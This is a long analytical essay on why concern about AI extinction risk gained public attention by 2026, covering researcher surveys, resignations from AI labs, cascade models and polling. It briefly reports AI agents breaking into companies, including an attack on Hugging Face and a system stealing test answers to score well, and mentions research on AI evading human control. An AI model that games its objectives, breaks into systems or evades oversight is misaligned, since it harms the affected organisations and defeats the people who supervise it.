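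Science fiction films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) had shown a very large audience what a hostile machine might do. The LessWrong poster found that, because of such films, ordinary people thought it obvious that nobody should build a superintelligence. The poster suspected that specialists were too condescending to make use of this. But the films also made the subject easy for experts to dismiss. In 2024 an AI researcher told a survey team, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and gave HAL 9000 and Skynet, the computers in the first two films, as examples. Familiarity may make an idea easier to believe but also more embarrassing to raise in public, as Hillary Clinton's advisers seem to have thought.

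### Distrust of the community

Other critics objected to the people giving the warning. Eight days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the software engineer Ian Duncan published a long essay, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026). It argues that the public cannot judge the warning without knowing about the rationalist community, in which friendships, love affairs and funding connect the staff of the labs, the safety institutes and the charities that pay for much of the research. Duncan describes a ceremony in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025, where nearly 500 people listened to readings and a choir while the chandeliers went out one by one. When the hall was darkest, the organiser told them he did not think humanity would survive. Duncan considers the event effectively a religious service. He calls the community a social scene and does not allege a conspiracy.

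The essay is hostile and does not address whether the argument for extinction risk is sound. Its point about connections is still relevant to readers who cannot check that argument themselves and must rely on how many experts accept it. If a hundred people have the same friends, read the same blog posts and apply to the same foundation, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred strangers.

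Distrust of the rationalist community does not fit the timing of the quiet years well, because few outsiders knew enough about the rationalists to dislike them before about 2020. The most prominent attacks came later, and public attention to AI risk grew alongside them.

Dylan Matthews was an exception, a journalist who met the community early. He went to an effective altruism conference in the summer of 2015 expecting to hear about malaria nets, but found that most people wanted to talk about AI. He wrote in Vox that a movement capable of helping the world's poorest people was letting a technology that did not exist distract it. He has since written that he was wrong. Part of his reasoning in 2015 was that a serious danger would have produced a visible reaction, such as joint statements from computer scientists or preparations by banks and insurers. People who reason this way take others'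 silence as evidence that there is no serious danger, and so stay silent themselves. Computer scientists had in fact issued a joint statement seven months before the conference, the open letter from Puerto Rico, but it did not mention extinction.

### What surveys of AI researchers found

A few famous scientists may not speak for their field, so surveys are a useful check. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and 31 per cent replied. On average, respondents saw an 18 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe if machines reached human level. However, the sample was an unusual mix of people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on human-level AI, members of a Greek professional association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. The most cited authors put the chance at 8 per cent.

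Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, improved on this in 2016 by inviting everyone who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences the year before. She and her colleagues asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run results. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Another team asked a similar question in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and Grace's group repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 a group at University College London instead asked researchers who had recently published AI papers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes this survey.

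| Year of survey | Survey team | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 352 of 1,634 invited (21%) | median 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | 373 answered this question | median 2% |
| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | 738 of about 4,270 invited (17%) | median 5% |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2,778 of about 20,000 invited (14%) | median 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome |
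| 2024 | O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 of 99,516 invited (4%) | 3% named existential risk as their main worry |

Most of the people invited to these surveys did not answer, and the share who did has fallen. The London team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who opened the questionnaire, but only 5.3 per cent finished it. Researchers who think about extinction may have been more willing to answer Grace's questions. At least one prominent sceptic, Thomas Dietterich, refused to take part. Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific society, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions in 2023 took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". He objected in particular to having to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine that could outperform people at everything.

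Wording also affected the answers. In 2022 Grace's group asked some respondents for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way this could happen, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. The respondents were evidently giving rough impressions, and a median of 5 per cent may mean little more than "unlikely, but I would not rule it out".

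The average can also mislead. When Grace's group put the first of these questions to 1,321 researchers in 2023, the median was again 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high numbers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had come to hear about the subject at Harvard answered nearly the same question before the event began, and their median was about 50 per cent. Answers also depend on how bad the event has to be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a median 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause a much smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage.

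O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3 per cent as evidence that extinction gets too much attention. A further 4 per cent of respondents named alignment and control, which the team counted separately. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs, and 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. This result is compatible with Grace's, because a researcher can think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and still worry more about fake news. Grace asked researchers what they believed, while the London team asked what was most on their minds, much as McCombs and Shaw had asked voters in Chapel Hill.

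Grace's 2016 survey supports the student's memories of polite strangers. Her group showed some of the researchers a summary of Russell's argument that a highly capable system might pursue the wrong goal. Seventy per cent said the problem it described was at least moderately important, but 63 per cent thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. When asked about research on AI's risks in general, 48 per cent wanted society to give it higher priority and 12 per cent wanted lower. So a year after Ng's remark about Mars, only a minority of those who answered dismissed the problem outright.

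Opinion seems to have shifted since. In August and September 2025, 20 of the 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, though the interviewers had looked for people who worked at frontier labs or had published on the topic. In November, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the most recent survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. People can hold that view on policy for reasons other than the risk of extinction, and no figure from 2016 or 2022 is directly comparable.

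### Whether the low attention was reasonable

People who defend the low attention of those years point out that officials have little time. In 2015 there was no superintelligence to inspect, test or regulate, and no existing system resembled one. Other AI systems were already hurting people in ways legislators could do something about. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 35 per cent for darker-skinned women and under 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The same year one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. In January 2020 the Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a picture of the thief.

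Some people who now take the danger seriously accept part of this defence. Conitzer writes that self-improving AI was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently, when frontier systems became good enough at programming, research and long tasks to make it plausible. Dario Amodei used a similar argument to explain why he had not supported a pause in 2023.

The defence works better for voters and legislators than for scientists and the foundations that fund them. Passing a law made little sense when there was no system to regulate, but research can take decades and should start before anyone needs the results. If the median answers of 2016 were even roughly right, a few hundred people was a very small number to have working on the problem.

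Public attention grew when people could use AI themselves, more than two years after the advance that had impressed specialists. In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer access to GPT-3, a language model that could pick up a new task from a few examples and write short computer programs. Some LessWrong members had thought both abilities were a long way off, and revised their expectations at once. The wider public barely reacted, and for the first year and a half OpenAI admitted only people from a waiting list. On 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which anybody could try for free. The model behind ChatGPT was an improved version of GPT-3, not much stronger than others that OpenAI was already selling to programmers.

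### Testing the explanations on 2014 to 2022

The specialists' reticence was probably not the main reason. Musk and Hawking took the warning to millions of people in 2014 and 2015, and within two years the White House had concluded that it should have little effect on policy. More outreach by MIRI would probably have met the same response. The specialists' belief that public policy was irrelevant better explains why they had few policies to offer. The signatories of the 2015 letter asked for research. In the 2023 thread, the researcher who had gone to work in industry said that the speed of the change had surprised him, and that he wished the community had prepared some "huge asks" in advance.

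Exclusion by outsiders explains fairly well why the subject was small in 2014 and 2015, but not why it stayed small after 2016, when OpenAI and DeepMind were hiring safety teams. If outsiders had still been shutting it out, alignment research should have struggled to enter conferences, companies and foundations, and most AI researchers should have told Grace that the risk was negligible. The conclusion that AI might cause extinction remained unwelcome, however, and researchers could publish more easily on problems such as robots that covered up messes if they left extinction out.

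The lack of an AI system that people could try for themselves explains the general public's limited interest better than it explains the experts' views. The experts' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although AI had improved enormously. Their sense of urgency, however, grew before the public had a system to try. In the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT, 69 per cent of respondents to Grace's survey wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, up from 48 per cent six years earlier.

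All of this is easier to see in hindsight. Matthews writes that he trusts the early worriers much more than he used to, because they were right that AI would become enormously important. They were right about that, but nobody can yet judge their separate prediction about extinction. Even in 2023, it was unclear whether more attention would help. That year, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the campaign had succeeded too early. If dangerous AI was still decades away, the member feared, people would look back in 2028 on a panic that had come to nothing and would not listen when the real danger arrived.

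An earlier campaign would also have had to rely on the theory of its time. In 2008, many specialists expected the danger to come from a small team with a brilliant idea, and few expected it to come from a chatbot built by a company with billions of dollars' worth of computers. They would have taught the public to fear small teams.

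## Whether events in AI or a chain reaction carried the warning

According to paddo, by 13 September 2026 Jacob Coxon's first post had drawn 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI, although Leike had held a far more senior job and Coxon had little new to report. Some observers think a familiar argument had become believable because AI itself had changed and its agents had broken into real companies. Others think the warning reached an anxious public and then spread mainly because many people were already sharing it.

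If people were responding to events in AI, their worry should have grown with the technology, much of it before Coxon resigned. If a chain reaction was responsible, similar warnings should have received very different amounts of attention, and attention should have grown far more than belief in the warnings.

### Drier ground

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks events in 2026 made the public more receptive to warnings about AI (*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, 2026). Many people had been "striking matches" about AI risk for years, he writes, but each warning held the attention only of those who already cared, and then faded. Events such as the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, then made more people outside the industry wonder whether they should care about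 AI. Lambert compares this change to damp ground drying around a fire. When Coxon resigned, much as other researchers had before him, the warning spread.

Lambert disagrees with the warning. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes seriously the chance that AI will cause disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He also expects smaller gains than the labs do from using AI to build better AI, because models are still weak at intuition and creativity. In his account, the events of 2026 made people ready to listen to the warning but did not show that it was right.

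The events do provide some evidence of extinction risk. The July break-ins support one step of the argument, that a system trained to get good scores may do harmful things nobody asked for. The mathematical result supports another, that machines will overtake people at difficult thinking. Somebody who had doubted both steps had good reason to raise their estimate of the danger, though stealing the answers to a test is far short of causing extinction.

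Lambert also writes that fear sells because it is the simplest story and people cannot look away from it. That was just as true when Leike resigned in 2024. Lambert needs this claim because favorable conditions explain why a warning could start to spread, but not why this one spread so far.

### How a cascade works

"Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation", a 1999 article by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how public alarm leads governments to spend heavily on some small dangers and neglect larger ones. It builds on a finding by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Somebody who has just watched a report on a plane crash will tend to overrate the danger of flying. Kuran and Sunstein added that conversation spreads this effect. When someone mentions a danger,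 others think of it more easily, judge it more likely, and mention it too.

People join in for two reasons. Some take other people's alarm as evidence of danger. Others have doubts but keep quiet because voicing them could make them look callous or ignorant. Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump. News coverage in 1978 turned it into a national emergency. The government moved hundreds of families away, and in 1980 Congress created Superfund, a programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein argued that studies had not shown serious harm to the residents' health, and that the fear had grown largely through repetition. However, there really were chemicals buried at Love Canal, and Superfund went on to clean up other dumps.

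Both motives probably played a part in September 2026. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong but would only say so anonymously is an example of the second. Lambert thinks some of the politicians who spoke up were just taking up an issue that was already gaining attention.

Economists have a simpler model, the information cascade, which shows how sensible people can end up copying each other even when nobody fears disapproval. In one example, a bag holds three marbles. A coin toss has decided whether two are red and one is blue, or two are blue and one is red, so the odds that the bag is mostly red start at 1 to 1. People come up one at a time, draw a marble, look at it in secret, put it back and announce whether they think the bag is mostly red or mostly blue. The colour each person draws matches the bag's majority colour two times in three. A red marble is twice as likely to come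 from a mostly red bag as from a mostly blue one, so each red draw doubles the odds that the bag is mostly red, and each blue draw halves them.

The first person draws a red marble and announces red, which makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of red. The second does the same, and the odds become 4 to 1. The third person draws a blue marble, which halves the odds to 2 to 1, so they should still announce red.

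The fourth person has heard three people announce red, but the third announcement adds no evidence, because the third person would have announced red after drawing either colour. The fourth person therefore faces the same odds as the third and should also announce red, as should everyone who follows. A thousand people may agree because of just two marbles. If they had all shown their marbles instead, the colours would have left almost no doubt.

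When the first two people disagree, the odds return to 1 to 1 and the next pair starts afresh. This assumes that anyone facing even odds goes by their own marble. A mostly red bag eventually sets off a run of "red" four times in five, and a mostly blue bag sets off a run of "red", which is then mistaken, one time in five. Good evidence makes a true cascade more likely to start, but once a cascade is under way, it spreads a false claim as easily as a true one, and observers can't tell which kind they are seeing. In the 1990s Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran a version of this game with students, who were paid for correct answers. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible, and some settled on the wrong answer.

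Lichtenberg rightly concludes that the size of Coxon's audience does not make his claim about AI more credible than the same claim from Hinton or Sharma. It does not make the claim less credible either. It is more useful to ask how many of the people who repeated the warning had evidence of their own. Evan Hubinger did. He had been saying similar things since at least 2022, so he was not copying Coxon when he replied to him. But the two worked for the same company and heard many of the same arguments, and two people who have seen the same evidence should count as one source. Most people who shared the post had no evidence of their own.

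Opinion formed this way is also fragile. In the game, somebody who publicly showed two blue marbles would bring the odds back to 1 to 1, no matter how many people had already announced red.

### Three resignations compared

The resignations of Leike, Sharma and Coxon are close to a natural experiment, because all three worked at frontier labs and announced on the same platform that they were leaving over their concerns.

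| | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Work | co-led research on aligning highly capable systems | led research on safeguards | trained models |
| Main complaint | products came before safety | the world faces several connected crises | two companies are gambling with everyone's lives |
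| Views | 6.1 million | about 1 million in 48 hours | 169 million in five days |

View counts don't measure how many different people saw a post. They also depend on how X chooses which posts to show each user, which changed between 2024 and 2026. Even so, a ratio of 28 to 1 is too large to dismiss as a measurement artifact.

The order of the three is hard to explain by rising stakes alone. AI improved enormously in the 21 months between Leike's resignation and Sharma's, yet Sharma's post drew a smaller audience. Sharma's count covers only two days, but a longer count would probably not have put Sharma far ahead of Leike, since Coxon's first post collected most of its views within one day. Rising stakes can explain the order only if the important events all came after February 2026. That is possible, since Claude Mythos appeared in April and the break-ins became public in July.

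The employees' letter of 28 July is a harder case, because it appeared less than two weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack. If conditions were right for a warning to spread by September, they were presumably almost right by late July. Lichtenberg counts the letter among the earlier warnings that produced no comparable response from both parties.

The warnings differed in more than timing. Coxon told readers in a few words what they stood to lose, while the earlier warnings were about one company's priorities, the world's troubles in general or a policy for pacing AI. Coxon also got more help from a colleague's response than Leike had. Sam Altman had agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", which sounded like a manager accepting criticism, while Hubinger gave a number for the chance that everyone would die. People outside the company helped too. *The Wall Street Journal*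 had an exclusive report ready, and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", appeared on Joe Rogan's very popular podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that campaigners knew of the resignation in advance, but he thinks nobody expected it to spread so far.

Three cases that differ in so many ways cannot show which difference mattered, and an experiment with pop songs suggests that none of them may have decided the outcome. In a study published in 2006, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 visitors to a website listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the titles. The researchers divided the others among eight groups and showed them how often members of their own group had downloaded each song. The groups produced different hits, and one song came first in one group and fortieth in another.

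The songs that visitors liked best when they could not see the counts rarely did badly in any group, so quality mattered. But among songs of reasonable quality, success depended heavily on which ones the first few visitors happened to choose. Coxon's post was short, clear and frightening, and it would probably have done fairly well in most versions of that week. Nobody can say whether it would have passed 100 million views in most of them, because the week happened only once.

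### Electricity bills and data centres

Lichtenberg thinks a third development prepared the audience: public opinion turned against data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Data centres were not a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023. Lichtenberg reports that separate tracking by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup showed opinion turning in February and March 2026, from a roughly even three-way split among Americans to majority opposition. Sharma resigned as this was happening, and Coxon half a year later.

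By September, 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity rates. Gallup and The Economist/YouGov both found that at least 71 per cent opposed having a data centre in their area, making data centres less popular than nuclear power plants. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both welcomed the industry but moved over the summer to pause or restrict it. In the first three months of the year, local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to the research group Data Center Watch. All these figures come from Lichtenberg's article, which used generative AI for research, though an editor checked it.

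The timing fits well, but the connection to extinction is loose, because people can resent a higher electricity bill without believing that AI could kill everyone. Distrust could be the link, if people who already think AI companies are harming their town find it easy to believe that the same companies are risking their lives. Politicians could be another link, since they could now please voters at home by criticising the industry. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in August that Americans were becoming more familiar with AI and more hostile to both AI and data centres. These trends fit with distrust spreading from one subject to the other, but they could also have separate causes.

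The political pattern counts against distrust as the main link. Opposition above 70 per cent must include many conservatives, and the restrictions in Texas came from a conservative governor. If anger about data centres made people fear extinction, conservatives should have become more afraid too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity, and 44 per cent in September 2026. Among liberals, the figure rose from 42 to 61 per cent. The backlash may explain why politicians of both parties were willing to attack AI companies, but it does not explain why fear of extinction grew among liberals and not among conservatives.

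### What people believed

Pollsters seldom repeat a question about AI often enough to show a trend, as Our World in Data points out. The most useful exception is a question about whether people are concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) put it to 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023, five days after *TIME* published Yudkowsky's article. YouGov repeated it that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two later results.

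| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024. AI became much more capable in those months, but governments and newspapers were losing interest in the danger. The fall in concern is what one would expect if people's answers followed the news more closely than the technology. Concern had recovered by the summer of 2025, a year before any agent broke into Hugging Face. The later surveys had only about 1,100 respondents, with a margin of error of about four points, so part of the recovery may be chance.

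People's own contact with AI gives the opposing view some support. In a YouGov survey from about the time of the April 2023 poll, 63 per cent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. At the end of 2024, concern was 49 per cent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Familiarity may give people reasons to worry, but people who find AI important, for good or ill, may also be more likely both to use it and to worry about it.

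The comparison of liberals and conservatives has only two dates, so it cannot show how much of the increase came after Coxon resigned. A gap between the parties had opened earlier. In February and March 2026, YouGov found 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans concerned that "a technology", not necessarily AI, would end the human race. President Trump's denials in September may have widened the gap, but they did not create it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that by 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Both groups had lived through the same break-ins, but only one had become more afraid of extinction, so people's political loyalties and the sources they trusted must have affected how they interpreted events.

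Three other polls produced rising figures, but they asked different questions and so don't establish a trend. In October 2025, a YouGov poll for Yahoo found that 53 per cent of Americans thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In mid-September 2026, a poll for *Politico* found that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of this. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an unsigned SmarterArticles blog post, reports both results and concludes that the week of the resignation "did move the numbers". Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

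The pollsters asked three different questions to get the figures of 53, 63 and 73 per cent, so the figures do not show a steady climb. Someone who shares Hubinger's view that the chance of AI destroying humanity is a little over 10 per cent would not call that outcome likely, but might well call it a moderate risk and would almost certainly be concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The same opinion could therefore produce a "no" in October 2025 and a "yes" in both September polls. Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), further obscured the difference between the questions by describing an estimate of risk as a fear.

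The 53 per cent is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the same survey, 63 per cent thought AI was likely to become too advanced for people to control, yet 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", as Android Central (2025) reported. At least 24 per cent must have thought both statements likely to be true. The two do not strictly contradict each other, but few people who had thought the matter through would hold both. Americans also tend to say yes when asked whether a catastrophe is likely. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 44 per cent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62 per cent thought the same of an act of God, and 25 per cent of an alien invasion.

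Answers to survey questions with stable wording show little sudden change. In the September Quinnipiac survey, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 per cent of respondents to an AP-NORC survey, conducted between 24 and 28 September, said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. In a different survey in June, before the break-ins became public, 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly. The surveys differed in method, but if the summer's events and the resignation had transformed opinion, the September figure should have been much higher than the June one.

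Longer-running survey data suggest that opinion shifted earlier. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. It has hardly moved since and was again 52 per cent in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The rise coincided with the arrival of ChatGPT, although concern among people under 30 kept rising afterwards. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them, but also that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered.

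Lambert's account fits the evidence on employment better. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026, when pollsters asked the same question (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Companies were by then selling agents that could do office work, so people had something to react to. In the same March survey, 80 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, which left little room for a further rise in September. Most people were therefore already concerned about AI when Coxon resigned, but many of them were worried about their jobs.

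### Whether the issue mattered more to them

Salience, or how much an issue is on people's minds, is harder to measure than belief. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the magazine The Argument found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). A quarter of all voters held the belief without naming AI as a top issue, and about 2 per cent did both. Only about 7 per cent of the voters who expected extinction therefore ranked AI among their top issues, hardly more than among voters in general, so the belief made almost no difference to what they wanted politicians to deal with.

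Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. On this view, a belief that people hardly act on can quickly become important, but only when an event affects them directly. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that the event would have to be a crisis.

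Coxon's resignation was not such an event for most voters. SmarterArticles goes further and claims that "nothing happened" in response to the warnings. It cites a London march that drew only about 300 people, though this was the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety, and a Gallup survey of Americans' worries in which AI was not among the 16 categories. Both are weak evidence, because the march took place in February and the survey in March, half a year before the resignation. Gallup also chose the categories itself, so the absence of AI from the list doesn't show that people weren't worried about it.

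The late September surveys are better timed but leave the question open. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many wanted it to protect workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose greatest worry about AI was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Respondents could call every goal important, so the answers do not show what they would give up for human control or whether they would vote on it.

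When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. Coxon had warned about the second danger three weeks earlier, but the first still worried more people. Even so, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans did worry about AI models acting on their own to hurt people.

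The polls therefore fit a chain reaction in attention better than a sudden change of mind. Belief in the danger was common before September, and answers to the stable questions barely changed. Within days, though, journalists and legislators were talking about it more. Events in AI still help explain this, because they gave them something definite to point to. In 2023 a senator had only an old blog post by Sam Altman to read aloud, but a senator can now investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

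### The long record of false alarms

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), published ten days after Coxon resigned, John Mueller thinks neither the facts nor the week's publicity needs much explaining, because predictions of doom never stop. Mueller is a political scientist who has long argued that governments exaggerate threats. After the First World War, a British prime minister warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Soon after the Second, H. G. Wells said that the end of everything people call life was near. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the most respected scholars of international relations, declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. The Cold War ended about a decade later with hardly a shot fired. Alarmists moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and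 as these threats subsided, Mueller writes, they "were left with AI".

He also thinks today's alarmists have learned from Morgenthau's mistake, since someone who gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade can never be embarrassed. If humanity survives, Mueller jokes, they will say they were 90 per cent right. The complaint is fair for any single forecast of that kind. Even Coxon's bolder prediction was only that things "could" be out of control by the end of 2027.

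Mueller's history is good evidence that eminent people can be far too confident and that widespread fear is a poor guide to danger. It is weaker evidence that the danger from AI is small. Suppose that seven past alarms had each carried a real 10 per cent chance of disaster. The chance that all seven would pass harmlessly is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, so a clean record would be unsurprising even if every alarm had been justified. The record also could not include an alarm that ended in extinction, because nobody would be left to write about it.

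The next European war came within a generation and killed tens of millions of people, though civilisation survived it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and another officer on board talked him out of it. The worst may not have happened because the risk was low, but it could also have been good luck.

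Another reply to Mueller draws on a *New York Times* editorial from the same morning, which he quotes with approval. It argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", but people usually have to be worried before they decide to restrain anything. Fear of nuclear war helped bring about test bans and arms-control treaties. If those treaties made war less likely, some of the predictions failed partly because people listened to them. Mueller would have to show that the world would have been just as safe without the alarm.

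He also gets the order wrong in his account of where the AI alarm came from. I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965, at the height of the Cold War. Bill Joy's essay in *Wired* and the founding of the Singularity Institute both came more than a year before the attacks of 11 September 2001 made terrorism the leading fear of the time. The first people to give the warning had not run out of other dangers to warn about, though some who took it up in 2026 may have.

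## The view that years of organised persuasion did it

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley in February 2026, seven months before Jacob Coxon resigned. That winter or spring, Sanders appeared in a widely shared video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, who had left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI could evade human control. By the time Coxon posted, Sanders and Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence.

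People who credit organised persuasion think it explains much of what happened in September. Wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a *Washington Post* story from April 2026 carried by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. Campaigners had briefed dozens of congressional offices, paid for videos that millions watched and found allies on the left and the right. Coxon's warning therefore reached some legislators who already knew what a superintelligence was, and campaigners who had proposals ready. Most of this work had not begun when Jan Leike resigned in 2024.

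If this view is right, the members of Congress who spoke first should have had more contact with campaigners than their colleagues did, and the proposals they turned to should predate the resignation.

### Fellows and think tanks

Congressional offices are small, and few of the people in them know much about AI. A fellowship gives an office a trained person whose salary someone else pays. Open Philanthropy put $2,869,940 into such a programme in January 2022. According to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, an invitation to later applicants, the foundation trained its fellows in policy and helped them find a place in a congressional office, an executive agency or a think tank. They worked there full-time for 6 or 12 months and could sometimes stay for a second term.

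The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit whose first funder was Open Philanthropy, arranges placements of one or two years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* lists Senate offices, congressional committees and the Defense Department among the hosts.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the nonprofit Horizon. Fortune (2023) noted critics' fears that the fellows would turn Washington's attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Tim Stretton of the watchdog Project on Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for Horizon's fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government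 offices, secured influence*. Horizon replied that it pursues no particular policy goals and does not screen applicants for their views. That only partly answers Stretton's objection, because a programme funded by Open Philanthropy will attract people who already share some of the donor's worries. But the arrangement was not unusual. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed fellows in Congress since 1973, and in 2023 Google, Microsoft and other technology companies helped to fund some of those working on AI.

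Fellowships explain little about September 2026. A fellow who started in 2023 would have left by 2025 unless the office hired them, and nobody has shown that the offices that reacted first had employed a fellow. Think tanks work even more slowly. They publish studies, supply witnesses for hearings and train people who later enter government, as Jason Matheny did when he moved from a Georgetown centre to the White House. Much of that centre's work was about computer chips, China and military uses of AI, so an official could rely on it for years without encountering the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

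Donors were much less willing to pay for lobbying. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group, said it existed to "directly convince Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation". It had drafted a model bill, ready for a legislator to introduce with few changes. In 2025 he wrote that the usual donors had turned the group down and that it would close within 30 days without new money. Donors trying to push a law through Congress would probably not have let this group run out of funds.

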